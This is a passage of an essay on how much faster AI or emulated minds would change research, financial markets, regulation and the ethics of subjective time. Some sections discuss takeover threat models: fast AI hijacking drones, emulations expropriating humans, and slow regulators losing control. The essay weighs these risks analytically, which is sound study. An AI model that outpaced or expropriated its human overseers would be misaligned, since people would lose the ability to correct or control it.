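Amdahl's law treats *p* as fixed, but fast workers can change it. For a worker at *s* = 50, planning that avoids an hour-long experiment saves time if it takes less than 50 subjective hours. Suppose the workers on the 100-hour project can halve the waiting by thinking three times as much. A human would then need 250 hours instead of 100, but the fifty-fold worker would finish in 14.8 hours instead of 21.6. This raises the speed-up over the original 100 hours from 4.6 to 6.8.

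Kokotajlo and Lifland based their forecast for automated coding on changes of this kind. They guessed that AI would speed up coding about 100 times but research as a whole only about five times, because teams would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They expected to reach even this figure only by reorganising the work:

- Giving most of the computing power to the most important project at any moment would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3.
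- Running smaller experiments where possible would add a factor of 1.2 to 2.
- Finding mistakes before a run, and stopping failed runs early, would add another 1.2 to 2.
- Testing more things in each experiment would add 1.1 to 1.5.

They subtracted a little because copies of one model might share the same blind spots.

These factors are guesses, and multiplying them can easily overstate the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied the same method to an AI that could do all of a researcher's work, they got a speed-up of 417. They found this implausible and instead chose 25, based mainly on surveys. In one of those surveys, current and former employees of AI companies estimated the total gain from many fast copies at about five times, but their estimates for the separate improvements multiplied to about 14. People may count the same saving twice, or forget that removing one delay exposes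 another. Some questions also need a large experiment, however much thought goes into its design.

Companies can shorten reviews more easily than experiments because they can choose to skip reviews altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between developers who see human review as an obstacle to the gains from AI and those who think humans must remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has adopted an extreme form of the first view and instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

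Automated review might catch as many faults as human review, and the stable rate of reversed changes at He's company is weak evidence that it can catch the obvious ones. But human reviewers also learn how a program works, and a machine's approval doesn't help them learn it faster. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what a model does in one. If checking takes one person three days, three people can keep up if they can divide the work. But if one person has to understand all of it, the company must either wait or proceed without that understanding.

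## High-frequency trading: what being faster than others does

Financial markets already bring together agents of very different speeds. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second. They share the market with slower programs and with people who take minutes or days to decide. A stock exchange handles orders in the sequence they arrive, so traders can't choose to wait for slower participants the way a software company can wait for its slower reviewers.

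### How a tiny lead earns money

Most exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Traders who post these offers provide liquidity, making it easy for others to trade. They earn the spread, the small gap between their buying and selling prices.

Suppose a dealer in New York offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, at 100.01 dollars each.

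1. In Chicago, the price of futures contracts on the same index jumps. A share of the fund is now worth 100.05 dollars.
2. The dealer's offer at 100.01 is still in the order book, though it is now out of date.
3. The dealer sends a message to cancel it, while several other firms send orders to buy at 100.01.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, its sender gains 40 dollars and the dealer loses 40. If the cancellation comes first, the dealer loses nothing.
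5. The other firms receive a message that they were too late.

Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives. Nobody in the example has secret information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of the market. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had the same equipment, an exchange that processes messages one at a time would have to handle one firm's message first.

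Only the order of arrival matters. Suppose firm A's message arrives 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the news and firm B's arrives after 110, so A wins the 40 dollars. If both firms become ten times faster, their messages arrive after 10 and 11 microseconds. A's lead shrinks from ten microseconds to one, but it still earns the whole 40 dollars. The argument from a uniform speed-up therefore holds among the racing firms, since the same firms win the same races and only their spending on equipment changes.

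Firms buy the faster equipment anyway. Suppose two equally fast firms share gains of 100 dollars an hour, and faster equipment costs 30 dollars an hour. The table gives one firm's hourly profit.

| | Rival keeps its old equipment | Rival buys faster equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its old equipment | 50 dollars | 0 dollars |
| Firm buys faster equipment | 70 dollars | 20 dollars |

Buying pays whatever the rival does, so both firms buy and each earns 20 dollars instead of 50.

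### Evidence from the races

Budish and colleagues studied trading on price gaps between Chicago futures and the New York fund. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each stayed about the same (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Traders had become about fourteen times faster at closing the gaps without competing the profit away.

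Part of the speed came from better connections. Chicago is about 1,150 kilometres from New York, so a signal in optical fibre takes at least 5.5 milliseconds. A microwave signal travels through air at almost the speed of light and takes about 3.8. A firm using fibre would lose every race on this route to a firm with a microwave link. Once every firm has such a link, there is little more time to save along the route, because the signals already travel at almost the speed of light. Firms can still save a little time at either end, and some have taken premises beside exchanges or even on exchange roofs.

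Ordinary market data contain completed trades but not the messages that came too late, so researchers could not see who had lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used data that included these failed messages. The data contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015, covering the 350 largest British companies. The exchange had recorded when each message reached the outer edge of its computer system.

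They counted a race when at least two traders went after the same offers, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which typically meant within about 180 microseconds. The exchange usually took about 150 microseconds to respond to a message, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to react. A person who needs a quarter of a second to react would need a speed factor of about 8,600 to react in 29 microseconds.

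There were an average of 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner's median lead over the first loser was 46 microseconds, and the most common lead was between 5 and 10 microseconds. The day's races in an average share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the eight-and-a-half-hour trading day, yet about 22 per cent of trading volume took place in them.

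Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and accounted for about 85 per cent of the losses, so they mostly beat one another, while slower traders rarely had a chance. In about 4 per cent of races the "wrong" message won, because processing times inside the exchange vary slightly. If firms became ten times faster and this variation stayed the same, their leads would shrink and decide the race less often. Speeding up only the firms would therefore not be quite uniform even among the racers, and it could eventually make a race more like a lottery.

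An average race was worth only about two pounds, and in roughly one race in five the winner was losing money a second later. Races in Britain were worth about 60 million pounds a year in total. For share trading worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues estimated about five billion dollars a year, or 2.3 to 8.4 billion under other definitions of a race. The global figure is much less certain because they extrapolated it from nine weeks of trading on one exchange.

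Investors pay part of the cost of these races, because dealers who expect to lose some of them ask for a wider spread to cover their losses. The average cost was about 0.005 per cent (half a basis point), or 50 pence on a trade of 10,000 pounds. Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. They thought that ordinary savers need not worry about their retirement money, but that the sums mattered to large investors.

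### Faster than rivals or faster than the news

A dealer can also benefit from speed without being faster than anyone else. If she can revise her offers only once a second, she risks a second of price changes before each revision. If prices move at random, the typical change grows with the square root of the time, so revising a thousand times as often makes the typical change between revisions about 32 times smaller. She can then accept a narrower spread, and investors who still take a week to decide pay less. Speed helps her because the events that move prices happen no faster than before.

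The history of trading costs fits this explanation. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic markets have made trading cheaper overall, and Sandberg attributes the spread of high-frequency trading largely to better liquidity and more informative prices. But most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people on trading floors. The later race from milliseconds to microseconds probably brought much smaller benefits, though costs in those years could have changed for other reasons.

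A principle Sandberg takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom helps explain why. The value of a discovery is the value of having the answer earlier than we otherwise would have. When the winner of a race updates an old price ten microseconds before the runner-up would have, everyone else gets an accurate price ten microseconds sooner. That is worth almost nothing to an investor who trades once a month, but the winner still collects the full difference between the old price and the new one.

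Haste can also make prices less accurate. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message on Twitter about the Yom Kippur war of forty years earlier, and the price of oil jumped. Sandberg points out that checking such a signal takes too long when a fast response matters. Once other traders have moved the price, a trader who acts on the truth alone may not profit.

### Price jumps too brief for human reaction

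Fast markets may also behave in ways that slow ones did not. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that a speed-up does more than make existing behaviour faster. They reported an abrupt change to a phase in which only machines could take part, with many extreme price movements lasting less than a second.

*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) looked for cases in which a share price moved at least ten times in one direction, by at least 0.8 per cent in total, within one and a half seconds. It found 18,520 between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. Sandberg summarises its explanation as a change that occurs when traders outnumber strategies and have too little time to process information. Many programs then have to use the same strategy, so they buy or sell together and the price jumps.

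If Johnson and colleagues are right, speeding up the traders changed the sequence of events as well as its pace. Their definition makes this hard to establish because its limit of one and a half seconds is in physical time. Ten successive trades that once took a minute can now take less than a second. More price movements would fall within the limit even if every trade and price movement had simply become a hundred times faster, in the same order as before. A better comparison would count trades instead of seconds.

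Later research casts doubt on the idea that programs trigger one another. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018), a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the crashes. A quarter of the prices had almost recovered after one trade, but fewer than 40 per cent recovered completely within 100 trades.

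*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) extended this work to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze. In a short squeeze, a rising price forces investors who had bet on a fall to buy, which raises the price further. Without those events, the 2021 total was still nearly twice the 2014 total.

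The gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened before an event, and the largest price jumps tended to involve little trading. Henrichs and colleagues infer that traders had cancelled offers and left gaps in the order book, so the next order moved the price a long way, whether a person or a program had sent it. Most events came shortly after the main trading session opened or closed, when many traders cancel offers. The patterns were broadly similar in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although programs had almost completely replaced human traders by 2021.

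This is better evidence for thin order books than for a new kind of machine behaviour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Henrichs and colleagues lacked complete order-book records and did not rule out other causes. But whatever the cause, nobody can step in during an event that lasts a second and a half.

Longer crashes are harder to explain. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that official investigators found no single clear cause for the sudden move in American government bond prices on 15 October 2014, though they stressed how closely human and automated traders depended on each other. Aquilina and colleagues mention that backlogs of messages may have contributed. An exchange that processes messages one at a time takes longer to get through a sudden burst, so faster traders can overload the computers they all rely on.

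### Auctions and deliberate delays

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived in each interval and process them together at a single price, so arriving first within an interval would bring no advantage.

In the earlier example, the dealer usually has time to cancel her offer before the next auction. If the news comes too late for that, the other firms have to compete on price. A firm that bids $100.02 beats one that bids $100.01, and another can bid $100.03, so competition pushes the price towards $100.05. The dealer then sells at close to the true value and loses little.

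A speed advantage matters only when the news arrives so near the end of an interval that the faster trader can act before the auction and the slower one can't. If news is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of this is

lead ÷ length of the interval

If an exchange batches orders every tenth of a second, a trader with a 10-microsecond lead has a one in 10,000 chance of benefiting from it on any given piece of news. In continuous trading, the same lead could decide every race to act on news.

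In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast. They expected batch auctions to attract more offers at each price and so make brief crashes less likely. That expectation is reasonable if thin order books cause most of these crashes.

Other proposals would delay orders on purpose, a device known as a speed bump. Delaying every message equally does nothing by itself. If A's message would have arrived at time *a* and B's at a later time *b*, a delay *d* changes the times to *a* + *d* and *b* + *d*, and A still wins. The delay has to spare somebody. If it applies to orders that take up existing offers but not to cancellations, a dealer can save an old offer whenever

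*b* < *a* + *d*

where *b* is now the arrival time of her cancellation. A dealer who is 50 microseconds slower than her rivals needs a delay of just over 50 microseconds. However, a long delay might let dealers withdraw offers whenever a trade looked bad for them, so that the prices in the order book would be less dependable.

Exchanges including the Investors' Exchange in New York and the London Metal Exchange have proposed speed bumps. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators about what to do. Their figure of 17 per cent is a forecast of what a reform might achieve, calculated from a continuous market rather than measured in a trial.

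A batch auction makes all the trading programs trade at intervals set by the exchange, but if the interval is a tenth of a second, a person still can't read the news and respond in time. A ten-minute interval would give people time to respond, but traders would then have to wait up to ten minutes to buy or sell.

### Races that nobody experiences

An investor who pays an extra 50 pence because of a race that lasted 46 microseconds still experiences the day at the normal pace, and we have no evidence that the programs experience anything. The speed factor of 8,600 calculated above compares reaction times and doesn't measure how much subjective time a program has, so we cannot learn from these markets whether a faster life would feel normal to whoever lives it.

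If emulated people traded at that speed, they would wait about six subjective days between races in the average large company's shares, and then win or lose each race by less than half a subjective second.

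## Human institutions beside faster minds

A stock exchange that collects orders in batches can make a trader's small speed advantage worthless. Nothing similar protects a legislature whose members think at *s* = 1 while the minds they govern think at *s* = 1,000. The legislators resemble Hutter's outsiders, except that they have to live with what the faster minds do. Their days feel as long as before, but they may no longer be able to decide anything in time, and each calendar year may be far more dangerous.

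### A century of events in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the first ten years. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months, and the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

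The 31 hours are alarming only if Kennedy thinks at his old speed. If he thought ten times faster (*s* = 10), they would feel to him like the original thirteen days. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that a uniform speed-up would not change the course of history, but they expect AI to speed up technology far more than it speeds up people. They therefore offer a second version, in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still takes a hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People then have a tenth of the usual waking time to understand each development.

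Institutions have fixed waiting periods. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason for the delay was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. If technology moved ten times faster and the rule stayed the same, 15 days would bring as much technological change as five months do now.

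In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think a century of technological progress in less than a decade is likely, because AI research effort is growing so much faster than human effort. They calculate that if present trends last until AI effort matches human effort, AI effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows less than 5 per cent. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

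An obvious response is to let AI systems deal with the problems that AI creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would work for some problems, and that AI advisers could help a great deal with others. But they list several reasons not to leave everything until later:

- Some problems will arrive before AI systems are both capable and trustworthy enough to solve them.
- Some opportunities will close early.
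- Early decisions will set precedents.
- Some measures take a long time to work, so people have to start them in advance.
- People may find it easier to agree on fair rules while they don't know who will benefit.

Only some of these reasons depend on human slowness. Companies could agree to share power while any of them might still win the race, but the eventual winner would have less reason to, even if everyone thought a thousand times faster. Slowness does matter when an institution takes five years to reform, which is a short time at today's pace but a long one if a century's change happens in a decade.

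### How a slow regulator loses control

Sandberg's steam-engine governor loses control when it reacts too slowly, because it is always correcting a situation that has already changed. A simple equation shows how slow is too slow for a regulator of this kind. Let *x* be how far a process has strayed from where the regulator wants it, *a* the rate at which the deviation grows if nobody intervenes, *b* the strength of the correction, and *τ* the delay between observing and acting:

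d*x*/d*t* = *a* *x*(*t*) − *b* *x*(*t* − *τ*)

A standard result for this equation is that the regulator can find a value of *b* that brings *x* back to zero only if *aτ* is less than 1. If a problem grows by 10 per cent a week and the regulator needs four weeks to respond, *aτ* is 0.4 and control is possible. If the problem and the regulator both speed up tenfold, *a* is ten times larger and *τ* ten times smaller, so *aτ* is still 0.4. If only the problem speeds up, *aτ* is 4 and no correction works. A weak correction fails to stop the growth, and a strong one overshoots because it is based on information that is four weeks old.

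Sandberg applies the same reasoning to empires, which can't hold a province if their army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to entrench themselves. Empires dealt with this by giving power to local governors, who could respond sooner. Faster thought without faster travel would strengthen the case for delegation, but it would also help the province to rebel. Many modern societies have layers that change at different speeds, from constitutions, the slowest, through laws and policies to fashions, the fastest. Sandberg warns that the slower layers lose meaningful control if they fall too far behind the faster ones. He thinks this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand how the financial products were changing.

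The equation describes a regulator that responds only to what it last observed. A regulator can do better by forecasting, or by deciding how to respond before a problem arises. For example, stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far. These act at the speed of the market but, as Sandberg notes, they respond only to events their designers described in advance.

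Nick Bostrom's classification of AI take-offs, as Sandberg summarises it, depends on the same comparison. A take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow take-off, society has time for considered responses. In a medium one, people can't deliberate at length but can carry out plans they made earlier. In a fast one, events move too quickly for human decisions to matter. The classes depend on how fast events move relative to the people responding, so a take-off that lasts one day is fast for a human parliament but takes 2.7 subjective years for minds at *s* = 1,000, enough time for a parliament of such minds to debate it over several sessions.

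### Thought in slow motion

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes showing people a slow-motion video of a railway station in which the passengers hardly move. He then asks them to imagine AI systems that decide and act ten million times faster than we do, so that they get through ten million subjective years in one of ours. To them, humans would look like plants or rocks. Critch tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and found that those who watched it spent much longer thinking of ways things could go wrong.

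His factor of ten million seems to come from dividing the speed of a transistor, roughly a billion cycles per second, by that of a nerve cell, roughly a hundred, which compares components rather than minds. Several readers found such a speed implausible for a whole mind, partly because of the heat it would produce, though one thought a hundredfold speed-up entirely plausible. The argument doesn't depend on a factor as large as ten million. People look almost frozen in the film, yet another reader calculated from the camera's frame rate that it is slowed only about 26 times.

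A more serious objection to Critch's word "actions" is that physical movement does not speed up to match thought. Moving an object a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. An AI that took over a military drone could therefore aim sooner but could not make the drone fly a hundred times faster. At *s* = 10,000,000, a half-hour lorry journey lasts 570 subjective years. To minds at that speed, the lorry and any machine they sent to harm us would look as motionless as the people.

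In this agents-only speed-up, the objection rules out humans being dismantled before they can blink, but it does not restore equality. One commenter compared the situation to a war in which one side gets only four days a year, which is about right for a hundredfold difference. Both armies march at the same pace, but one has a hundred times as long to think about each march. Much of what matters in politics and business also consists of messages, payments and software, which move quickly. If the fast side depends on slow human helpers, it has a reason to find ways of doing without them. Sandberg expects the same of fast systems generally, since the slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation.

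### Which clock danger runs on

If faster minds become dangerous to humans, the risk per calendar year depends on whether the danger builds up over their subjective time or over calendar time. Caplan raised this in his dispute with Hanson about *The Age of Em*. Hanson had expressed a reasonable hope that ems would let humans live off their investments, because humans and ems would rely on the same legal, financial and political systems. Caplan replied on Econlib that ems experience millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40 per cent.

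If the chance is the same for every generation and the generations are independent, the chance of expropriation within *n* generations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This reaches 40 per cent at about 102 generations. At 25 subjective years per generation, 100 generations take 2,500 subjective years, so Caplan's figure implies that ems run at about *s* = 2,500. That is within Hanson's range for typical ems, but well above his central value of 1,000.

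| Speed factor | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 18% |
| 2,500 | 100 | 39% |
| 4,000 | 160 | 55% |

Caplan then said that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the era. His figures don't support that, since 40 per cent is less than an even chance and people can lose their property without dying. But the general point holds at lower speeds. At *s* = 1,000, the chance over a two-year era is 33 per cent, although each generation of ems regards the risk as slight.

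Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he replied that he had never meant to offer so much reassurance, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, a reply to another critic on Overcoming Bias, he called what comes after that era the main thing for humans to worry about, because it might be an even faster-changing society. He also concedes in his book that human property may be protected only as long as em civilisation stays stable, and that nobody can promise this over tens of thousands of subjective years. He and Caplan therefore both measure political stability on the ems' clock.

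The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has questioned measuring danger by that clock. He recalled an analysis of historical wars that found little sign that wars became more frequent as economies grew. Together, people in larger economies and populations also make many more important decisions per year. If neither growth nor the number of decisions made wars more frequent in the past, he argued, calendar time may be the better measure of danger. He also doubted that faster thinking matters in itself. If people thought a hundred times faster but each made a decision only once a century, he would expect fewer wars than now.

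Barnett's critics replied that past growth never made anyone think faster. A larger population does not greatly increase the rate of grand strategic decisions, since a meeting between leaders takes about as long as it always did. If the leaders thought a thousand times faster, the meeting would take a thousandth of the time, and the next crisis might come correspondingly sooner. They also pointed out that there have been too few wars to measure such effects reliably, and Barnett called his own evidence highly tentative.

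The critics seem right about what the historical record can show. It covers a world with more people in it, and, as with Hutter's virtual world, adding people is different from running the same people faster. But their reply doesn't establish that wars would speed up along with the minds. A war between fast minds might still need factories, fuel and troops, which take as long as before, though a dispute over who controls an account or a computer network might not need them.

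Barnett also argued that AI systems may never run at such speeds. He saw a trade-off between thinking fast and thinking well, and guessed that for the most important decisions people would settle on systems within a factor of about ten to a hundred of human speed. On Caplan's assumptions, that range would lower the annual chance of expropriation to between 0.2 and 2 per cent. Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4 produced text more slowly than GPT-3.5, a single comparison between two early models. His critics expected strong demand for speed as well as quality.

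Asteroids don't raise this difficulty, because their rate of impact in objective time doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe ending humanity is below one in 870,000 per objective year. For minds at *s* = 1,000 exposed to the same hazard, the chance is below one in 870 million per subjective year.

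Humans who live beside fast minds could face more political danger, even if the fast minds find politics no more turbulent than before. If fast minds have a revolution once per subjective century, as some human countries have, a human at *s* = 1 lives through ten of them a year.

### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as several countries having nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from the change to a new condition, such as the invention of superintelligent AI, and ends once the change is complete. Sandberg explains that moving faster reduces a state risk because the world spends less time exposed to it, whereas moving more slowly reduces a transition risk by leaving more time to prepare. Extra time helps more when people can learn from experience than when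 the solution has to come from foresight.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a mathematical model of state risk. They write *A* for the level of technology and *δ*(*A*) for the hazard rate at that level, where the bad event is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The chance of surviving forever is

e^(−*X*), where *X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) d*t* = ∫ *δ*(*A*)/(d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

The second form of the integral adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of years. The rate of progress, d*A*/d*t*, is in the denominator, so passing through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk incurred there. If the total *X* is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't make it more likely. If *X* is finite, acceleration lowers it. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model, because a constant hazard rate, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

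The result assumes that each level of technology has a fixed hazard rate per calendar year. The rate could instead be fixed per subjective year for minds that have sped up along with technology. The table uses the example of a dangerous stage that would last 50 years at today's pace, with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year.

| What runs ten times faster | Length of the stage | Hazard rate per calendar year | Chance of catastrophe during the stage |
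|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 years | 1% | 39% |
| Technology | 5 years | 1% | 5% |
| Technology and the events that lead to catastrophe | 5 years | 10% | 39% |

In the last row, the world gets through the dangerous stage in a tenth of the time but faces just as many crises. This is the argument from a uniform speed-up, applied to risk. Acceleration improves the odds only against dangers that don't speed up too, such as a natural pandemic or an ageing missile system that may fail on any given day.

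Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which acceleration is disastrous. They suppose that the hazard rate is *A* multiplied by a second quantity, *x*, which falls as safety policies and tools improve. Technology can speed up, but safety improves on a fixed calendar:

*δ* = *Ax*, with *x* = 1/(1 + *t*)²

If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total *X* is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, *X* is infinite and nobody survives. If safety and technology had both gone through their original history twice as fast, *X* would have fallen from 2 to 1. This small example may be more relevant to human institutions beside faster minds than the main result is.

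They answer that safety policy is unlikely to ignore technology in this way. In the fuller version of the model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, as pollution has done in some countries. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner, and the prospect of a valuable future justifies more caution even before that future arrives.

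This seems a sound argument about what people will want to spend, but it is less convincing about whether they can spend it in time. The planner in the model adjusts policy at every moment, without hearings, elections or 15 days' notice. A rich government can afford a larger correction even if its regulator takes four weeks to respond, but in the control equation a larger correction doesn't help once *aτ* exceeds 1.

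Transition risks, which arise from development itself, need a different calculation. A reader of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* imagined that growth stopped for a thousand years. He would have expected the danger to fall almost to zero, since nobody would be inventing anything new, but the draft's model seemed to keep it constant. The 2024 version therefore adds a section on transition risks. If each invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, faster development only brings the same risks forward, while stopping development avoids the risks from inventions not yet made.

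Going faster does add transition risk if inventions are more dangerous when they arrive close together. In the newest version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the condition is that the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which means that each further increase in the rate adds more danger than the last. As an illustration, take a hundred years of development at today's pace, with a state risk of 0.4 per cent a year and a transition risk of 0.1 per cent a year that grows with the square of the pace *v*. The total is

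*X* = 100 × (0.004/*v* + 0.001*v*)

| Pace compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.05 | 57% |
| Same | 0.40 | 0.10 | 39% |
| Double | 0.20 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Ten times | 0.04 | 1.00 | 65% |

The safest pace in this example is twice today's, and much slower or much faster paces are riskier. The figures are invented, but they show why the disagreement over speed is partly about quantities nobody has measured. In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A hundredfold or thousandfold acceleration could still exceed that rate.

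### The 2026 debate about pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world does not yet have such tools. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

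Reports differed over what the signatories wanted. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described a plea to slow AI so that safety and security measures could catch up. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories were asking for ways to coordinate in future, not for anyone to change the pace now. The second reading is closer to the letter's text. On either reading, the request makes sense only if something important does not speed up as much as AI. If laws, safety research and public understanding all did, slowing AI would gain nothing.

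In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions, which move at a fixed human pace, to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at major AI companies.

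In MacAskill and Moorhouse's terms, stretching a century of change from ten years to twenty would be like increasing people's waking time from one hour and forty minutes a day to three hours and twenty. The extra time would help with decisions that depend on human deliberation, but it wouldn't help people who have already made up their minds, and a government that wasted the first ten years might also waste the next ten.

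Governments can sometimes act quickly. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. Export controls existed before officials needed them for these models, much like the prepared plans that still work in Bostrom's medium take-off. The letter requests tools that people would likewise develop at human speed now and could use quickly later.

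An AI company has little reason to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may soon need to slow, but that none can risk slowing first. They resemble the trading firms that all bought faster equipment, but an exchange can impose batch auctions on everyone who trades there, while no existing body can set the pace for AI companies in every country.

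Others think slowing down is dangerous. *AI acceleration*, an issue of the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work to argue that going through ten risky steps in five years is safer than doing so in twenty. It concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. It also mentions the economist Chad Jones, whose model supports more caution. In that model, even unlimited wealth might not justify a chance of extinction for people who care a lot about risk, although longer lives might justify some risk.

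Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result gives less support to this view than the newsletter suggests, because it concerns speeding up all technology together, including protective technology. They note that it may be safer to speed up vaccines and hold back tools for engineering pathogens than to speed up or slow down everything. Slowing the most advanced AI while other research continues would be a selective change of this kind, but it could still do harm, for example if the delayed AI would have produced the vaccines.

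A slowdown would also have to limit automated research, not only the release of new models. Suppose a government orders a six-month review before a company may release a new model, but lets the company's AI researchers keep working at *s* = 50. During those six months, the researchers get 25 subjective years. By the time the reviewers finish, the company may have a much more capable model that nobody outside has examined. The letter proposes to pace the research itself.

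## A fast mind in pain or in prison: which duration counts

For a conscious person in a prison cell at *s* = 50, a six-month wait would be 25 years of confinement. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload (an emulation) sentenced to four years in prison. If the court counts calendar years, the sentence might last millennia for the prisoner, but if it counts the years the prisoner experiences, the sentence might be over in a couple of days. They also ask whether we should help a fast AI in pain before a human in pain, because the AI experiences more subjective time during each second of delay.

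| Speed factor | One objective minute of pain | Four objective years in prison | Four subjective years in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 subjective minute | 4 subjective years | 4 objective years |
| 50 | 50 subjective minutes | 200 subjective years | 29 objective days |
| 1,000 | 16.7 subjective hours | 4,000 subjective years | 35 objective hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 subjective years | 4 million subjective years | 2.1 objective minutes |

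They propose the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They offer this as an example of a claim that could settle such cases, and say that they do not argue for it.

A prison sentence can also have aims that don't depend on the prisoner's experience. If the court wants to impose a loss in proportion to the crime, the prisoner's clock seems the right one. But if it wants to keep him away from human victims for four years, 35 hours is too short. The court could achieve both by running him at *s* = 1 for the whole term, so he serves four years on both clocks. But if his family stay at *s* = 1,000, they will live through 4,000 years before his release.

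Kolber argues in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* that two people who serve equal terms in the same prison have identical punishments in name only. Human prisoners all have a speed factor of 1, but two uploads with the same temperament could serve the same calendar term while one experiences a thousand times as much subjective time as the other.

Much depends on what will end the pain. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to repair the fault that is hurting an upload. At *s* = 1,000, the upload suffers for almost a subjective week before the repair. If its owner slows it to *s* = 1, it suffers for ten subjective minutes. By Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, slowing the upload is a great kindness, but if objective duration counts, it achieves nothing, because the pain lasts ten minutes at either speed.

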